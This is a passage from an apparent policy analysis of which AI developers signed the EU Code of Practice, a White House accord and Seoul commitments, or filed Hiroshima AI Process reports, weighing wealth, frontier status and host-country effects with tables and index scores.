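Companies' responses to the index show the same lack of connection with wealth. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, which is what we would expect if such work were a burden on small firms. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, while Writer and AI21 Labs answered the questions. Rich companies didn't disclose more either. The established firms in the index averaged 41.0 and the start-ups 40.4. (The paper's text gives 46.4 for established firms, but that is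 their average without xAI.)

Small companies also make up much of the EU Code's membership. The European Commission's list of 21 full signatories includes Almawave, Bria AI, LINAGORA and Pleias alongside Google and Microsoft. The list doesn't show whether small firms are as likely to sign as large ones, because nobody has published a count of the small providers that could have signed. The AI Office contacted more than 30 silent companies in August 2026, which suggests that there are many providers besides the well-known developers.

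The table has the same limitation. Wan and colleagues chose prominent companies, so even the start-ups are unusually successful. The studies of the chemical industry covered more than a thousand firms, many of them small, and could detect an effect of size that wouldn't show up among 15 well-known developers. Wealth may help explain why Google signs and a typical AI start-up doesn't, even if it doesn't explain why Google signed the Code and Meta refused.

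### Wealth, the frontier and the invitation

Rich companies are also more likely to build the most advanced models and to receive a government invitation, so wealth can appear to matter when the actual cause is one of those two factors. Comparing the EU Code, which any provider could sign, with the accord, which began at a White House lunch, partly separates the three factors. The next table divides the 15 developers into three groups of five. The frontier developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

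| Group | Signed the EU Code in full | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Other established firms | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Other start-ups | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The three groups signed the Code at similar rates, so neither wealth nor being at the frontier made much difference when every company had the same opportunity to sign. All the frontier developers signed the accord, and Nvidia was the only other company that did. The accord's terms are meant for frontier developers, so the list of signatories reflects its design as well as companies' willingness to sign.

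Wealthy developers didn't always sign, since Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the accord. Wealth may still have affected which developers were invited, since reaching the frontier takes a great deal of money and a company that isn't well known in Washington is unlikely to get an invitation.

IBM is the most useful case for separating the effect of wealth from that of frontier status. It is a large, established company, but it told the index's researchers that its flagship model had cost about $10 million. It signed the first three pledges but not the accord. Its omission from the White House's list suggests that wealth alone is not enough to put a company there. DeepSeek and Alibaba are harder to interpret because they are Chinese, which may explain their absence from American and European pledges better than money or technology does.

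### Joining by publishing answers

Companies take part in the Hiroshima AI Process in a different way, by reporting how they follow its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 countries began the process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the form that organisations use to report. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

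An organisation joins by publishing its answers, so it has to do the work before it gets any credit. A Seoul signatory, by contrast, received publicity almost nine months before its safety framework was due. But the OECD publishes the answers without checking them, so a report is evidence that a company was willing to describe its practices, but not evidence that the description is accurate.

When the form was launched, 13 companies promised to complete it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies. Twelve published reports in April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. (Two American entries on the OECD's list are unnamed. They are probably Google's, since *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the policy research group CAIDP,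 lists Google among the first to report.) All 13 kept their promise, compared with 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories. The Hiroshima promise was easier to keep, because a company can answer the questions without having a safety framework or agreeing to stop developing a dangerous model.

By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. The next table compares developers that reported with those that did not.

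| | Published a Hiroshima report | No Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the EU Code in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | IBM, Mistral, Writer |
| Signed one chapter or none | AI21 Labs | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Nvidia, xAI |

Companies that signed the Code were considerably more likely to have filed a report, but the exceptions make it hard to attribute this to transparency. IBM and Writer have the two highest scores in the index but did not file, while AI21 Labs, which has the third highest, filed a report without signing the Code. The five scored developers that filed averaged 45.4, compared with 37.8 for the eight that did not. Removing IBM widens this gap to 15.8 points, whereas it narrowed the gap for the EU Code.

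An organisation doesn't seem to need to be rich to take part. Those that filed range from Microsoft to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and many are not AI developers at all. The OECD wants more small organisations to take part, and it launched a revised form in June 2026. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the simpler process would particularly help small and medium-sized firms, IT-Online reported.

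The host country seems to matter more. Eleven of the 44 or so organisations are Japanese. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and helped announce the revised form. Korean companies were also prominent among the Seoul signatories. A government that hosts a pledge can contact local companies directly, and those companies may value its goodwill more than foreign companies do.

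The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year, but only 16 of the 25 that filed in 2025 had updated theirs by 19 November 2026. Those 16 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or AI21 Labs. Amazon had filed its first report only about a year and three weeks earlier.
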